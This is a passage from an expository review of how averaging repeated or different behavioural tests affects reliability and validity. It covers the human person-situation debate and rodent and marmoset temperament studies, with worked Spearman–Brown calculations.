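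Researchers can also misjudge how many trials are enough when the trials share errors. Nakagawa and colleagues warn that repeatability over short periods tends to overestimate long-term consistency, because temporary outside influences persist from one measurement to the next. In the example, two trials of the same test on the same day would correlate at 0.50 instead of 0.37. The Spearman–Brown formula would then predict a reliability of 0.88 for the average of seven trials that day, but lasting differences in how the animals behave in that test would account for only 0.65 of the variance in the averages.

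Averaging over more days does not remove every error. Bright light that slows every rat equally does not change their ranking, but a bias that differs between animals does. For instance, many tests of timidity require the animal to move, so a lethargic rat may look timid in all of them. If half of the individual variance of 0.20 reflected general activity and half reflected timidity, twelve different tests would still have a reliability of 0.75, but timidity would account for only about 0.38 of the variance in the scores. With more and more such tests, reliability would approach 1, but half of the variance in the scores would then reflect activity. Lee and Harris note that variation in bias, if it enters a reliability coefficient at all, counts as true variance and makes reliability look higher. The remedy is to include tests in which a bold animal has to stay still, so that activity raises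 some scores and lowers others.

For averaging to help, the tests must also have a trait in common. Suppose timidity is the only stable trait that affects a rat's open-field score, so that a single score with a reliability of 0.37 correlates with timidity at √0.37, or 0.61. If that score is averaged, with equal weight, with a test of grip strength, which is unrelated to timidity, the correlation with timidity drops to 0.61/√2, or 0.43. For an outcome that correlates with timidity at 0.60 and not with grip strength, the correlation between the score and the outcome drops from 0.36 to 0.26.

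Reliability may rise at the same time. If grip strength has a repeatability of 0.90, the average of the two tests has a reliability of about 0.64, compared with 0.37 for the open field alone. The experimenter's score is now more consistent but measures timidity less well. Coefficient alpha, the statistic researchers most often report for the reliability of a set of items, doesn't rule out this problem either. Lee and Harris list using alpha to check that items measure one thing as a common mistake, since its derivation doesn't require that they do.

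Adding an unrelated test lowers reliability less in a larger battery, but it still lowers it. If three tests correlate with one another at 0.20 through a common trait, their average measures that trait with a reliability of 0.43. Adding a fourth test of the same kind raises this to 0.50, while adding an unrelated test instead lowers it to 0.35.

The obvious way to check a new test is to see whether it correlates with the others, but this requires many animals if each one takes each test only once. Researchers would need about 194 animals to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.20 from zero. If each animal took each test three times, the expected correlation between the averages would rise to about 0.34, and about 64 animals would be enough.

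## What did human psychology find when it aggregated behaviour?

Averaging different tests works only if the tests reflect a shared trait, and psychologists spent decades arguing over whether tests of human character do. Both sides accepted the arithmetic of averaging but disagreed about which measurements to average and what an average leaves out.

### Honest in one test, dishonest in the next

The most heavily cited data in the dispute come from American schoolchildren in the 1920s. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 pupils 33 behavioural tests of honesty, altruism and self-control, disguised as ordinary lessons, games and contests. Their *Studies in the Nature of Character* appeared in three volumes between 1928 and 1930. In one test of honesty, the researchers collected an exam, secretly recorded the answers, and handed the papers back for the pupils to mark themselves, so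 that any changed answers would show. In one test of altruism, each child received a pencil case containing several items and could give some to children who had none.

A child's behaviour in one test poorly predicted the same child's behaviour in another. Single tests correlated at about 0.20 on average, which is only slightly better than chance for ranking any two pupils. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is largely a collection of specific habits that children learn in specific situations.

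They also wrote that one test of cheating measures a pupil's tendency to deceive no better than one test measures intelligence, but that ten tests of classroom cheating would safely predict a pupil's average over ten similar ones. The Spearman–Brown formula supports the second claim, since ten tests that correlate with one another at 0.20 have a combined reliability of 0.71.

Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* used the low correlations between people's behaviour in different situations as evidence against broad traits. According to Fleeson, in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, the studies Mischel reviewed consistently found correlations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. Personality questionnaires predicted behaviour in particular situations no better. Mischel accepted, however, that intellectual abilities and styles of thinking were probably consistent.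 In a later account of the book, he wrote that researchers since Hartshorne and May had expected people to keep a stable rank order on any given dimension of behaviour, and had been looking for personality in the wrong places.

Many personality psychologists objected, but most of their early replies conceded that a person's responses are not consistent across situations. One reply was that the same trait can produce different behaviour in different places. Another, which Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen put forward in 1974, was that only some people are consistent on a given trait, and that researchers should find those people first. In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, Diener and Larsen (1984) pointed out that all of these defences make this concession.

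### Averaging over days

Seymour Epstein thought instead that the low correlations came from measuring each behaviour only once, which is like judging a pupil's mathematics from a single sum. He tested this in four studies, published in 1979 as *The Stability of Behavior*. Small groups of students kept daily records for several weeks. In one study, they wrote down and rated their most pleasant and most unpleasant emotional experience of each day. He also used ratings by observers and more objective measures, such as lateness and heart rate.

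Epstein then correlated one day with another, the average of two days with the average of two others, and so on until he was comparing all the odd days with all the even ones. Many correlations between single days were below 0.30. When each average covered around two weeks, many were above 0.80. This is about what the Spearman–Brown formula predicts, since a correlation of 0.25 between single days implies one of 0.80 between two twelve-day averages. The averaged behaviour also correlated with scores on standard personality questionnaires, which single-day behaviour had hardly done.

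In a second paper in 1980, Epstein extended the argument to laboratory psychology. He argued that experiments that measure each person only once have the same unreliability, and that this helps explain why so many findings fail to replicate.

Epstein's method doesn't test whether a person behaves consistently across different situations. A student's odd days and even days contain much the same lectures, friends and meals, so a high correlation between them shows that the student's average is stable over time, given the life that the student leads. A student who is always late for lectures but never late for dates would still have a stable average for lateness.

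### Averaging over days does not make situations agree

Mischel and Philip Peake pressed this point in 1982, in *Beyond Déjà Vu in the Search for Cross-Situational Consistency*. They studied how conscientious 63 students at Carleton College in Minnesota were. Other Carleton undergraduates had supplied the behaviours and settings they considered relevant. The final list had 19 measures, including class attendance, punctuality with assignments and the tidiness of the student's room. Observers recorded each behaviour repeatedly over the semester.

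This design let Mischel and Peake separate two things that Epstein's averages had mixed. Temporal stability was the correlation between a behaviour and itself on other days, and cross-situational consistency was its correlation with a different conscientious behaviour. For single observations, the average correlation was 0.29 for stability and 0.08 for consistency. When they averaged each behaviour over repeated occasions, stability rose to 0.65, much as Epstein would have predicted, but consistency rose only to 0.13. A student whose room was tidy in October usually had a tidy room in November, but knowing this barely helped predict whether the student handed in essays on time.

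Measurement error can't explain most of the gap. If the averaged measures had a reliability of 0.65, correcting for the remaining error would raise the typical correlation between two behaviours from 0.13 to only 0.20 (0.13/0.65). About 13% of the variance in an averaged measure was shared across behaviours, about 52% was stable but specific to one behaviour, and 35% was error. The stable, behaviour-specific part, which generalizability theory calls individual-by-situation variance, was therefore about four times as large as the variance of the general trait.

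Mischel and Peake also tested Bem and Allen's proposal, and found that students who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent from one situation to another than students who considered themselves variable. But within a given type of situation, the behaviour of the self-described consistent students was more stable over time. Mischel and Peake suggested that the everyday belief in traits arises because people see someone repeatedly do the same typical thing and take the repetition for a general disposition.

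Epstein replied in *The stability of confusion* (1983). The defenders of aggregation mainly argued that Mischel and Peake had averaged over days and not over situations. This made their measure of each of the 19 behaviours more precise, but they still compared the behaviours two at a time. Each correlation was therefore between two single items, like two questions from an intelligence test, which nobody expects to agree closely.

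Mischel and Peake's 19 behaviours correlated at 0.13 on average, which gives their combined score a reliability of 0.74 under the Spearman–Brown formula. Observing only one of the behaviours, however many times, could never raise the reliability for general conscientiousness above 0.20. Two conscientious acts were therefore only weakly related on average, but the ranking of the students over all 19 was fairly dependable.

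However, a reliability of 0.74 does not prove that the 19 behaviours reflect one trait. Some of them may form clusters, such as tidiness in several places or diligence in several courses, and a few clusters can produce a respectable reliability without any broad trait of conscientiousness. Douglas Jackson and Sampo Paunonen made a similar argument in 1985. They thought Mischel and Peake had pooled behaviours from several narrower traits, and that the average correlation of 0.13 understated the consistency within each one. Their argument supports the existence of traits narrower than conscientiousness.

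### Averaging over tests

In 1983, J. Philippe Rushton, Charles Brainerd and Michael Pressley made the best-known case for combining different tests. Their paper, *Behavioral Development and Construct Validity*, returned to the schoolchildren. Their principle of aggregation holds that the sum of several measurements is a more stable and representative estimate than any one of them. They applied it to a dozen areas of research, from judges' ratings to the emotionality of rats, where weak correlations had led people to doubt that there was anything to find.

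Hartshorne and May used five tests of altruism, including the pencil-case test. Any two of them correlated at about 0.20. Rushton and his colleagues pointed out that the combined score on all five correlated at 0.61 with a child's reputation for altruism among teachers and classmates. The teachers' and classmates' ratings correlated with each other at about 0.80. Tests of honesty followed the same pattern. A battery of tests of cheating by copying correlated at 0.52 with a second battery covering other kinds of classroom cheating.

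In the altruism tests, 0.20 is the correlation between one test and another. The 0.61 is the correlation between five tests together and the opinions of people who knew the child, so it is evidence of validity. People sometimes mistakenly quote it as if averaging had raised the tests' reliability from 0.20 to 0.61. The reliability of the battery is the correlation we'd expect between it and a second battery of five similar tests. By the Spearman–Brown formula, this is 5 × 0.20 / (1 + 4 × 0.20), or 0.56, which is close to 0.61 only by coincidence.

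Comparing 0.20 with 0.61 also exaggerates how much the averaging achieved, because 0.20 is the correlation between individual tests, while 0.61 is the correlation between the five-test total and reputation. The fair comparison is between a single test's correlation with reputation and the total's. If the five tests are equally weighted, these figures imply that a single test correlates with reputation at about 0.37 on average. Combining the tests therefore raised the correlation with reputation from about 0.37 to 0.61, which is a large gain but smaller than usual accounts imply. A single test of altruism also had some validity, more than its weak agreement with the other tests suggests.

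One reason is that reputation is itself an average of what teachers and classmates have seen of a child on hundreds of occasions, in lessons and in the playground. Correlating a single test with a measure this stable involves much less error than correlating it with a less stable one. Reputation may also contain a halo effect. If teachers think well of obedient or clever children in general, and such children also score well on the tests, the correlation of 0.61 partly reflects something other than altruism.

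Still, the results from the schoolchildren are better evidence for a broad trait than Epstein's diaries, because the five tests differed from one another and the raters had not seen the test results. On the narrower question of whether averages agree across different tests, the cheating batteries are better evidence still, because they compare behaviour with behaviour. The two batteries correlated at 0.52, compared with 0.20 for single tests. But both took place in the classroom, so they don't show how a child who copied answers behaved at home.

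### What an average deletes

Mischel eventually changed his argument. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) conceded that averages over enough situations can correlate very highly and show real differences between people in almost any kind of social behaviour. They objected that averaging treats a person's variation between situations as error. If a boy is calm with other children and aggressive with adults all summer, that difference is a lasting fact about him. They call such a regularity an if-then pattern: if A, he does X, but if B, he does Y.

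Their evidence came from a six-week residential summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. To find out which situations mattered, the researchers first asked children and staff to describe particular campers and noted the conditions they attached, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Two features stood out: whether the encounter was friendly or hostile, and whether the other person was a child or an adult. The researchers used these to define five situations, which were teasing or a friendly approach from a peer, and praise, a warning or a time out from an adult.

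For each kind of behaviour, the researchers scored every child relative to what was normal in that situation, because a pattern that all children share, such as being more aggressive when teased, does not distinguish one child from another. This gave each child a profile of five scores showing where the child was unusually aggressive and where unusually mild. The researchers then divided the encounters into two sets, drew up a profile of each child from each set, and correlated the child's two profiles. If the variation around a child's average were only noise, these correlations would average zero.

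The mean correlation for the stability of the children's profiles was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. One child, whose profile was very stable at 0.89, was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult warned him, and slightly less so than average when a peer approached him kindly. Another child, whose profile was less stable at 0.49, was most aggressive relative to the others when a peer approached him kindly, and about average when an adult warned him.

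Mischel and Shoda repeated the analysis with only the three hostile situations, to check whether the profiles showed only that some children react badly to hostility and others don't. The mean correlation was 0.48 for verbal aggression and 0.45 for compliance, so the children were distinguishing between kinds of hostility. For whining it dropped to 0.08, not significantly different from zero.

These correlations are moderate and are averages over the group, so a profile of five points (or three) is weak evidence about any particular child. The researchers also had to average over many encounters of each type to see the profiles at all. A single outburst at a counsellor can't reveal an if-then pattern, because it might have happened on a bad day. They disagreed with Epstein over whether to go on and merge the five situations into one number.

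Merging situations into one score can hide differences between children. Suppose one child scores 2 standard deviations above the mean for aggression with adults and 1 below with peers, and another has the reverse pattern. If the two kinds of encounter count equally, both children average 0.5 standard deviations above the mean. That average may be enough for choosing which child needs extra attention overall, but it doesn't help decide who should share a cabin with younger boys. Mischel and Shoda compare the average to a climate record, which correctly shows that San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles but does not explain or forecast the weather.

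They also returned to the Carleton students. Among those who considered themselves consistently conscientious, situation profiles correlated at nearly 0.5 from one time to another, while the other students' profiles were hardly stable. The students who believed they were consistent were right in the sense that their pattern across situations was fairly stable over time, even though their level of conscientiousness differed between situations.

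Mischel and Shoda's if-then argument treats individual-by-situation variance as something to measure, while averaging over many situations treats it as error. Their claim is different from the case for averaging and doesn't refute it.

### Averages in everyday life

Diener and Larsen had meanwhile collected repeated reports from 42 students at the University of Illinois. For six weeks, the students wore watches with alarms that went off at two random times a day. At each alarm they rated how they felt and recorded what they were doing, which gave 3,512 reports, about 84 per person. The researchers could then correlate students' average feelings in one kind of situation with their averages in the opposite kind.

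| Response | Social or alone | Novel or typical | Work or recreation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Negative feelings | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Positive feelings | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Physical activity | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Productivity | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Sociability | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Students who were happier than others at work were mostly also happier at play. But students who felt sociable while working, meaning that they wanted company at that moment, were no more likely than others to feel sociable during recreation. Noise can't explain this, because each student's average sociability was fairly dependable within a given kind of situation, with reliabilities between 0.66 and 0.88. More weeks of reports from the same situations would not have changed the result. An overall average for sociability would have been stable, but it would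 have described few of these students well in any particular setting.

The correlations for mood are far higher than the 0.13 that Mischel and Peake found for averaged behaviours, probably in part because moods carry over from one activity to another more easily than habits of tidiness do. The categories were also much broader. "Work" covered some 28 moments per student, presumably spent on all sorts of tasks, so each average included many situations as well as many days. The students also reported on themselves, so those who saw themselves as cheerful could have rated their mood higher every time. Diener and Larsen checked for socially desirable answers and for individual ways of using the rating scale, and found that these made little difference. Removing their effects lowered the three-week stability of positive feelings only from 0.79 to 0.76.

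Diener and Larsen also estimated how strongly moods at two single moments in different situations would correlate. For positive feelings, the estimates were 0.08 to 0.11, which is probably too low. They match the result of running the Spearman–Brown formula backwards, which assumes that the correlation would reach 1 with enough reports. If people's rankings really differ between situations, the correlation stays below 1 however many reports are averaged, and the calculation overstates the noise in single moments. Even so, moods at single moments correlate much less strongly than averages do.

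They also cautioned that, when comparing studies, a correlation may be larger because the researchers averaged more observations, not because the underlying relation is stronger. Equally consistent people could produce a correlation of 0.30 between two single days and 0.81 between two ten-day averages.

Twenty years later, Fleeson argued that both sides had been right. In his studies, people carried small electronic organisers for a few weeks and rated their behaviour several times a day on scales from 1 to 7, such as how extraverted they were being. The typical person's ratings varied more from moment to moment than average ratings varied from person to person. Behaviour varied about as much as emotion, which most people think of as fleeting. *How Stable, Really?*, a review of research on fluctuations in personality, describes the same result in Fleeson's later work, with especially wide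 swings in extraversion and conscientiousness.

But when Fleeson averaged each person's ratings over a week and compared them with another week, the correlations were around 0.9. Both findings can be true because behaviour that is nearly unpredictable from hour to hour can still have a stable weekly average. Suppose two random moments from the same person's life correlate at only 0.20, and people report five times a day. A week then has 35 reports, and the formula gives a correlation between weekly averages of 35 × 0.20 / (1 + 34 × 0.20), or 0.90.

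Mischel and Peake's distinction still applies to that 0.9. Two ordinary weeks contain similar situations, many of which people choose. Someone who goes to a party every Friday will have a high average for extraversion every week, whether or not they would talk much at a funeral or in a new job. This hardly matters for describing how a person typically lives, but it matters a lot for predicting their behaviour in circumstances they have never been in.

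Questionnaires offer a further check, since people fill them in before anyone records their behaviour. Fleeson and Gallagher (2009), in *The Implications of Big-Five Standing for the Distribution of Trait Manifestation*, combined fifteen such studies. Questionnaire scores on the five broad traits that most personality researchers use correlated at 0.42 to 0.56 with people's average behaviour, and at almost 0.60 in the most strictly selected studies. These correlations are well above those Mischel had reported for particular acts, and averaging could produce most of the difference. For example, if a questionnaire correlates at 0.50 with a person's true average, and behaviour at a single moment has a repeatability of 0.25, the questionnaire will correlate with behaviour at that moment at only about 0.25.

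Even with a correlation of 0.56, a questionnaire accounts for less than a third of the differences in average behaviour. The same people filled in the questionnaire and rated their own conduct, so someone who wrongly believes they are hard-working could score high on both. Hartshorne and May's data are old and come from crude tests, but they don't have this problem because the researchers recorded what the children did and other people reported the children's reputations.

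## Does aggregation improve the measurement of animal temperament?

In people, averaging behaviour over days greatly increased its apparent consistency within each situation but increased its consistency across situations far less. Fewer studies have directly tested averaging in animals, and most of them used rats or mice. They show a clear benefit from repeating the same test. The benefit of combining different tests is harder to establish, because nearly every study that added tests also added trials.

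### Averaging over days in the open field

Klaus-Peter Ossenkopp and Dwight Mazmanian published one of the first animal studies of aggregation in 1985, though Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley had already summarized its results in 1983. Ossenkopp and Mazmanian scored rats in the open field on several measures of fear. The average correlation between measures was 0.17 when each score came from a single minute, 0.37 when it came from a whole session, and 0.55 when it came from all the sessions together.

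Measures taken in the same session may agree partly because of the rat's state that day. If that were the only reason, averaging across sessions would have shrunk the shared part of the scores and the remaining noise equally, leaving the correlation at about 0.37. The further rise to 0.55 suggests that the measures also reflect a lasting difference between rats, at least in how they respond to that arena.

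Tachibana (1985), in *Higher reliability and closer relationship between open-field test measures on aggregation data*, tested 80 young male rats for three minutes a day on four consecutive days. For ambulation (how much a rat walked), correlations between one of the first two days and one of the last two ranged from 0.14 to 0.47. The average of the first two days correlated with the average of the last two at 0.51.

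The table compares his results for all seven measures with the Spearman–Brown prediction, which starts from the mean of the four single-day correlations.

| Measure | Single days (mean) | Two-day averages, predicted | Two-day averages, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulation | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Rearing | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Entering the inner square | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Defecation | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
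| Time until first defecation | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Urination | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Time until first urination | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The predictions are all within 0.04 of the results. Close agreement was expected, because the correlation between two averages depends almost entirely on the correlations between the days that go into them. The experiment is more useful for its estimates of those day-to-day correlations. They show that differences between rats in the open field are only weakly consistent from day to day, so a single three-minute trial is a poor measure of any one rat. With a day-to-day correlation of 0.35, the ambulation score would need eight days of testing to reach a reliability of 0.80.

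Tachibana also tested whether averaging strengthens the correlation between different measures. Hall had treated defecation as a sign of timidity, so rats that defecate more should walk less. On single days, the correlation between defecation and walking ranged from 0.01 to −0.19. Averaging two days gave −0.11 for the first half of the experiment and −0.29 for the second, and averaging the last three days gave −0.22. The correlation reached −0.40 only when he also averaged the four rats from each litter.

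Tachibana had a good statistical reason to average by litter, because littermates resembled one another in defecation and so were not independent subjects. But a correlation between litter averages describes families, which share genes, a mother and a nest. It doesn't show that a rat that walks less than its own brothers also defecates more than they do. It also rests on only 20 litters, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.72 to 0.05.

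*The third component, or intangible variation, is relatively consistent along time* (Vidal, 2015) describes a later experiment with mice that found a stronger link without averaging over families. Vidal tested 40 mice four times each between the ages of about 8 and 22 weeks and averaged each mouse's rank over the four trials. Walking near the wall of the open field then correlated with defecation at −0.78 in males and −0.50 in females. Because the mice all came from one inbred strain and were almost identical genetically, inherited differences are unlikely to explain the result.

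Vidal's mice also show how much correlations between averaged scores can vary between small groups. Each mouse also took the elevated plus-maze test, which uses a raised platform with two walled arms and two open ones. Among the 21 males, average walking near the wall of the open field correlated at 0.74 with average walking in the walled arms of the maze. Among the 19 females, the correlation was 0.05. The females came from two batches that differed significantly on this correlation, so 0.05 may not describe either batch well. Averaging four trials per animal can make each animal's score fairly reliable, but 20 animals are too few to estimate a correlation precisely.

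### Several behaviours in one trial

Measuring more behaviours in the same trial takes much less work than running more trials, since the animal is already in the arena and the camera is on. Tachibana's data suggest why it also helps less. A rat's ambulation (walking) correlated more strongly with its rearing on the same day (0.67 to 0.79) than with its ambulation on another day (0.57 at most).

Averaging two behaviours from the same trial helps less than averaging one behaviour over two days, because both behaviours reflect the rat's state that day. Tachibana's figures allow a rough comparison. If ambulation and rearing reflected exactly the same lasting differences between rats, which is the most favourable case for combining them, their average from one trial would correlate with the same average on another day at about 0.44. Ambulation or rearing alone, averaged over two days, reaches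 more than 0.50.

*How do we characterize temperament?* (*Animal Behaviour*, 2023) directly compares combined and single behaviours. The researchers tested male rats in five different arenas, then repeated all five tests at two later times. The rats lived alone in a controlled laboratory to keep differences in their surroundings from affecting the results. For each arena, the researchers used factor analysis, which finds groups of measures that rise and fall together, and gave each rat a factor score for each group. Most of the groups matched familiar temperament labels such as boldness and activity.

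If combining behaviours averages out the important errors, the factor scores should have been more consistent than single behaviours. The researchers found no strong evidence that they were, either over time or across arenas. Distance travelled alone was highly consistent, as were behaviours related to boldness and sociability, while aggression and exploration were less so. Fratkin and colleagues had already pooled studies of dogs and found composite measures no more consistent than single ones.

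This result does not rule out a gain from averaging over days, because each factor score came from one arena on one occasion. The researchers could instead have used the same data to average each rat's distance over the three times or the five arenas.

### Three anxiety tests, three times each

Varga and colleagues tested aggregation in rodents most thoroughly. They used the open field, the elevated plus-maze and the light-dark test, in which a dark compartment opens onto a lit one. In all three, an animal can explore an exposed area or stay somewhere safer. The main groups were 54 male rats, 27 female rats and 40 male mice. The rats took the tests in one of six fixed orders, so that no test always came first.

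To combine measures with different units, the researchers rescaled each one:

scaled score = −(animal's value − lowest value in the group) / (highest value − lowest value)

If the rats in a group spent between 10 and 110 seconds in the open arms, a rat that spent 60 seconds there would score −0.5. The boldest rat would score −1 and the most anxious 0. They then calculated three kinds of score:

- A single measure came from an animal's first trial of one test. For rats it was the time spent in the exposed area, and for mice the number of times they entered it.
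- A summary measure averaged the repeated trials of one test. For rats it combined time and entries, while for mice it used entries only.
- A composite averaged the scores from the different tests, using either one trial of each or all three.

Single measures did not correlate consistently across the three tests, although all three are supposed to measure anxiety. Summary measures did correlate significantly, in both rats and mice. The researchers tried many combinations of behaviours and sessions and gave each a complexity score, the number of behaviours multiplied by the number of sessions. The correlation between tests rose by about 0.019 for each point of complexity, so going from one behaviour in one session (1 point) to three behaviours in three sessions (9 points) would add about 0.15.

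A rise of 0.15 is a real improvement, but another laboratory would probably find a smaller one. The researchers chose which behaviours to keep partly by how strongly they correlated between tests. They dropped the time an animal took to enter the exposed area because it correlated poorly. Any measure chosen this way will look somewhat better in the data used to choose it than in new data.

The shared element may also be general activity rather than anxiety, since an active mouse enters every part of an apparatus more often. Distance travelled was among the most consistent behaviours in the five-arena experiment, and in Vidal's study, male mice that walked a lot in one apparatus also walked a lot in the other.

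*Inter-individual differences in laboratory rats* is less encouraging about agreement between tests.

That study of three behavioural tasks tested rats in the open field, the plus-maze and a T-shaped maze, and found no set of behaviours that correlated across the three. The researchers concluded that the tests measure different things and should not be used interchangeably. However, the repeatabilities were only 0.18 to 0.36, so noise could have hidden a shared trait.

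### Predicting the fourth week

After the three weeks of testing, Varga and colleagues repeated each test once under lighting meant to be more frightening. Summary measures predicted behaviour in this fourth round better than single measures did, and composites did better still, with a correlation as high as 0.78.

The 0.78 is mainly evidence of consistency within these three tests. The animals went back into the same apparatus, so a lasting dislike of heights, for example, would have affected the plus-maze score both before and after the lighting changed. Male rats spent about as long in the lit compartment of the light-dark test as before, so the new lighting did not make that test more frightening for them, and predicting their behavior in it amounts to predicting the result of a repeated test.

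The researchers compared each score with a score built in the same way from the fourth week, so a composite of three tests predicted another composite of three tests. Averaging therefore reduced the noise in both the predictor and the outcome. A composite would predict a single later trial less well.

The researchers also used a machine-learning method to find which earlier scores best separated the more anxious rats from the less anxious ones in the fourth week. For each test, the best predictor was an average of earlier trials of that same test. The average used two trials for the light-dark test, three for the open field, and two for the plus-maze. One would expect this if a good part of each rat's score is lasting but specific to the test.

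Fear conditioning is a harder check because it does not reuse any of the three tests. An animal learns to fear a place where something unpleasant has happened, usually a mild electric shock, and researchers then measure how much it freezes. In a separate group of 28 male rats, Varga and colleagues measured freezing in a different, safe place, which indicates how far the fear has spread. Single measures from the anxiety tests predicted this freezing poorly, and summary measures, especially composites, predicted it better.

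The improvement with composites is the best evidence in the study that averaging over different tests captures something general. But 28 rats are too few to estimate the size of the improvement precisely, and the researchers sorted rats into high and low freezers with only weak accuracy. None of the scores predicted how strongly the rats startled at a loud noise. Varga and colleagues take this as a sign that their scores are specific to anxiety. It could equally mean that the trait is narrower than its name suggests, since one might expect an anxious rat to startle more.

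Levels of the stress hormone corticosterone did not correlate with the anxiety scores either, whether the researchers measured them at rest or just after a test. The tests raised the hormone sharply in the group as a whole, but its level did not distinguish the anxious rats from the calm ones.

### Genes that go with the scores

Varga and colleagues also looked for genes whose activity varied with anxiety. They ranked rats by their composite scores, took every second one until they had 27, and measured gene activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in controlling anxiety. Averaging over repeated trials tripled the number of genes associated with the light-dark score and increased the number associated with the plus-maze score eightfold. It made no difference for the open field, where neither single-trial nor averaged scores were associated with any gene.

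For the light-dark test, most of the genes associated with the first trial were also associated with the average. For the plus-maze, the single trial and the average gave largely different sets of genes. This may be because the first light-dark trial was already a fair measure of a lasting difference, while the first plus-maze trial mostly reflected the rat's state at the time. The genes associated with single measures were mainly involved in metabolism and stress, while those associated with averages were mainly involved in the brain's capacity to change. This is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

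The composite of all nine trials was associated with only two genes. If the three tests measured one trait with a clear signature in this part of the brain, averaging them should have made that signature easier to find. Varga and colleagues call the result "somewhat disappointing" and point out that the tests were associated with largely separate genes, so each may reflect a different form of anxiety. The low count is therefore evidence against treating the composite as a better measure of one underlying trait.

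These gene counts are all weak evidence, however. With 27 rats and thousands of genes, small changes in the data can move many genes across the threshold for significance. When the researchers measured 45 of the genes again with a second method, the two sets of measurements correlated significantly for only 8. They explain that most of the other differences in gene activity were too small for the second method to detect reliably.

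### Repeats, different tests or more data?

An average of nine trials has three advantages over a single trial, because it covers more days, more kinds of test and more behaviour. Varga and colleagues mostly compared scores that differed in more than one of these ways. The summary measures for their rats added a second behaviour as well as two more trials. Their composites did better than the summary measures, but each composite used three times as many trials.

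The effect of repetition is easier to isolate in the mice, because their single and summary measures both used only the number of entries and differed only in the number of trials. The summary measure still predicted behaviour in the fourth week better. Repetition therefore helps even when nothing else changes, as Tachibana's results with rats had already suggested.

Another experiment in the same study allows a rough comparison between repeating one test and mixing different tests. The researchers raised 30 male rats, some in isolation from weaning and others in groups of four, and tested them in the plus-maze and the light-dark test. Isolation is known to make rats more anxious, so a better measure should show a larger difference between the two groups. The table gives that difference in standard deviations.

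| Rounds averaged | Plus-maze | Light-dark test | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| First two | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| First three | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

In the plus-maze, no single trial showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons, but the average of two trials did. In the light-dark test, one trial did as well as three. How much averaging helps evidently depends on how noisy the test is. In this study, the light-dark test was the most repeatable and the plus-maze the least.

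With the number of trials held at two per rat, the table shows a difference of 0.96 for two light-dark trials, 0.90 for one trial of each test, and 0.64 for two plus-maze trials. With 30 rats, the gap between 0.96 and 0.90 is not meaningful. But a researcher who did not know which test was better would have been safer using one of each than picking a test at random and repeating it.

These figures compare groups, so they show how sensitive a score is to isolation, not how well it ranks individual rats. An experiment on whether repetition or variety improves ranking would need to compare scores from three trials of one test with scores from one trial of each of three tests. It would then test which scores better predict behaviour in another setting. The fear-conditioning group took all the necessary tests, but it would need to be several times larger.

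Varga and colleagues recommend three light-dark trials, a day apart, for most purposes. One trial reached about 80% of the best prediction of behaviour under the harsher lighting, and two reached 96%. This is sensible advice for a laboratory that wants an efficient measure, but three trials of the same test are weaker support for calling a rat anxious in general. The researchers also suggest combining the light-dark test with the plus-maze to assess an animal's anxiety more fully.

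### Test batteries over several years

Researchers can retest longer-lived animals years later to see whether a battery gives the same result. For *Temporal consistency and ecological validity of personality structure in common marmosets* (2021), Šlipogor, Massen and colleagues gave captive marmosets, small South American monkeys, the same five tests in 2012 and 2016. One test recorded the monkey's ordinary activity, and three others presented a new object, a new food or a toy snake hidden in leaves. In the fifth, the monkey could take mealworms lying near a lychee, which marmosets treat as a threat, probably because its skin looks like a snake's.

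Each time, the monkeys went through the battery twice, two weeks apart. The researchers kept the behaviours that were repeatable over those two weeks, averaged the two sessions, and grouped the behaviours that varied together into broad components, including Boldness and Exploration. Among the 13 monkeys tested in both years, scores on these two components were highly consistent across the four years.

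A marmoset can become a grandparent within four years, so this is strong evidence of lasting differences. It is weaker evidence for aggregation. The battery averaged over sessions, tests and behaviours at once, and the researchers first removed behaviours that were not repeatable, which by itself would have made the final scores more consistent. The sample was also only thirteen monkeys, so even a correlation of 0.70 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24 to 0.90.

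The monkeys whose breeding status changed between 2012 and 2016 became bolder. This counts as inconsistency in a reliability coefficient, but it may be a real change in temperament. Averaging the 2012 and 2016 scores would have hidden the change and described the animals inaccurately at both ages.

Šlipogor and colleagues also ran an adapted battery with 18 wild marmosets in Brazil. The components were somewhat similar to those in captivity, except that boldness around food and boldness towards predators were separate. Réale and colleagues had raised the question of whether these two are one trait. The split is tentative because a statistical check supported only two components, and boldness towards predators was the third. The wild monkeys also took the tests in family groups, where a shy animal may behave differently because a bold relative has gone first.

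A battery for infant rhesus macaques gave less stable results. *Repeatability of measures of behavioral organization over two years* reports that male yearlings' composite temperament scores were poorly associated with their scores in infancy. Among females, only nervousness carried over, and only moderately. Direct observations in a holding cage were more consistent. The researchers suspect that small shifts in how the rated items fitted together may have affected the composites. Infants also change quickly, so the same tests may not measure the same thing a year later.

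### When repetition changes the test

Animals get used to tests, which limits how much repetition can help. Schrader, Taylor and colleagues (2018), in *Repeated elevated plus maze trials*, put eight rats through thirteen 15-minute trials in the maze, two per week. Their overall movement did not change significantly, but the trend line for time in the open arms rose from about 93 seconds in the first trial to about 243 in the last. The rise was uneven, and the rats as a group never came to prefer the open arms.

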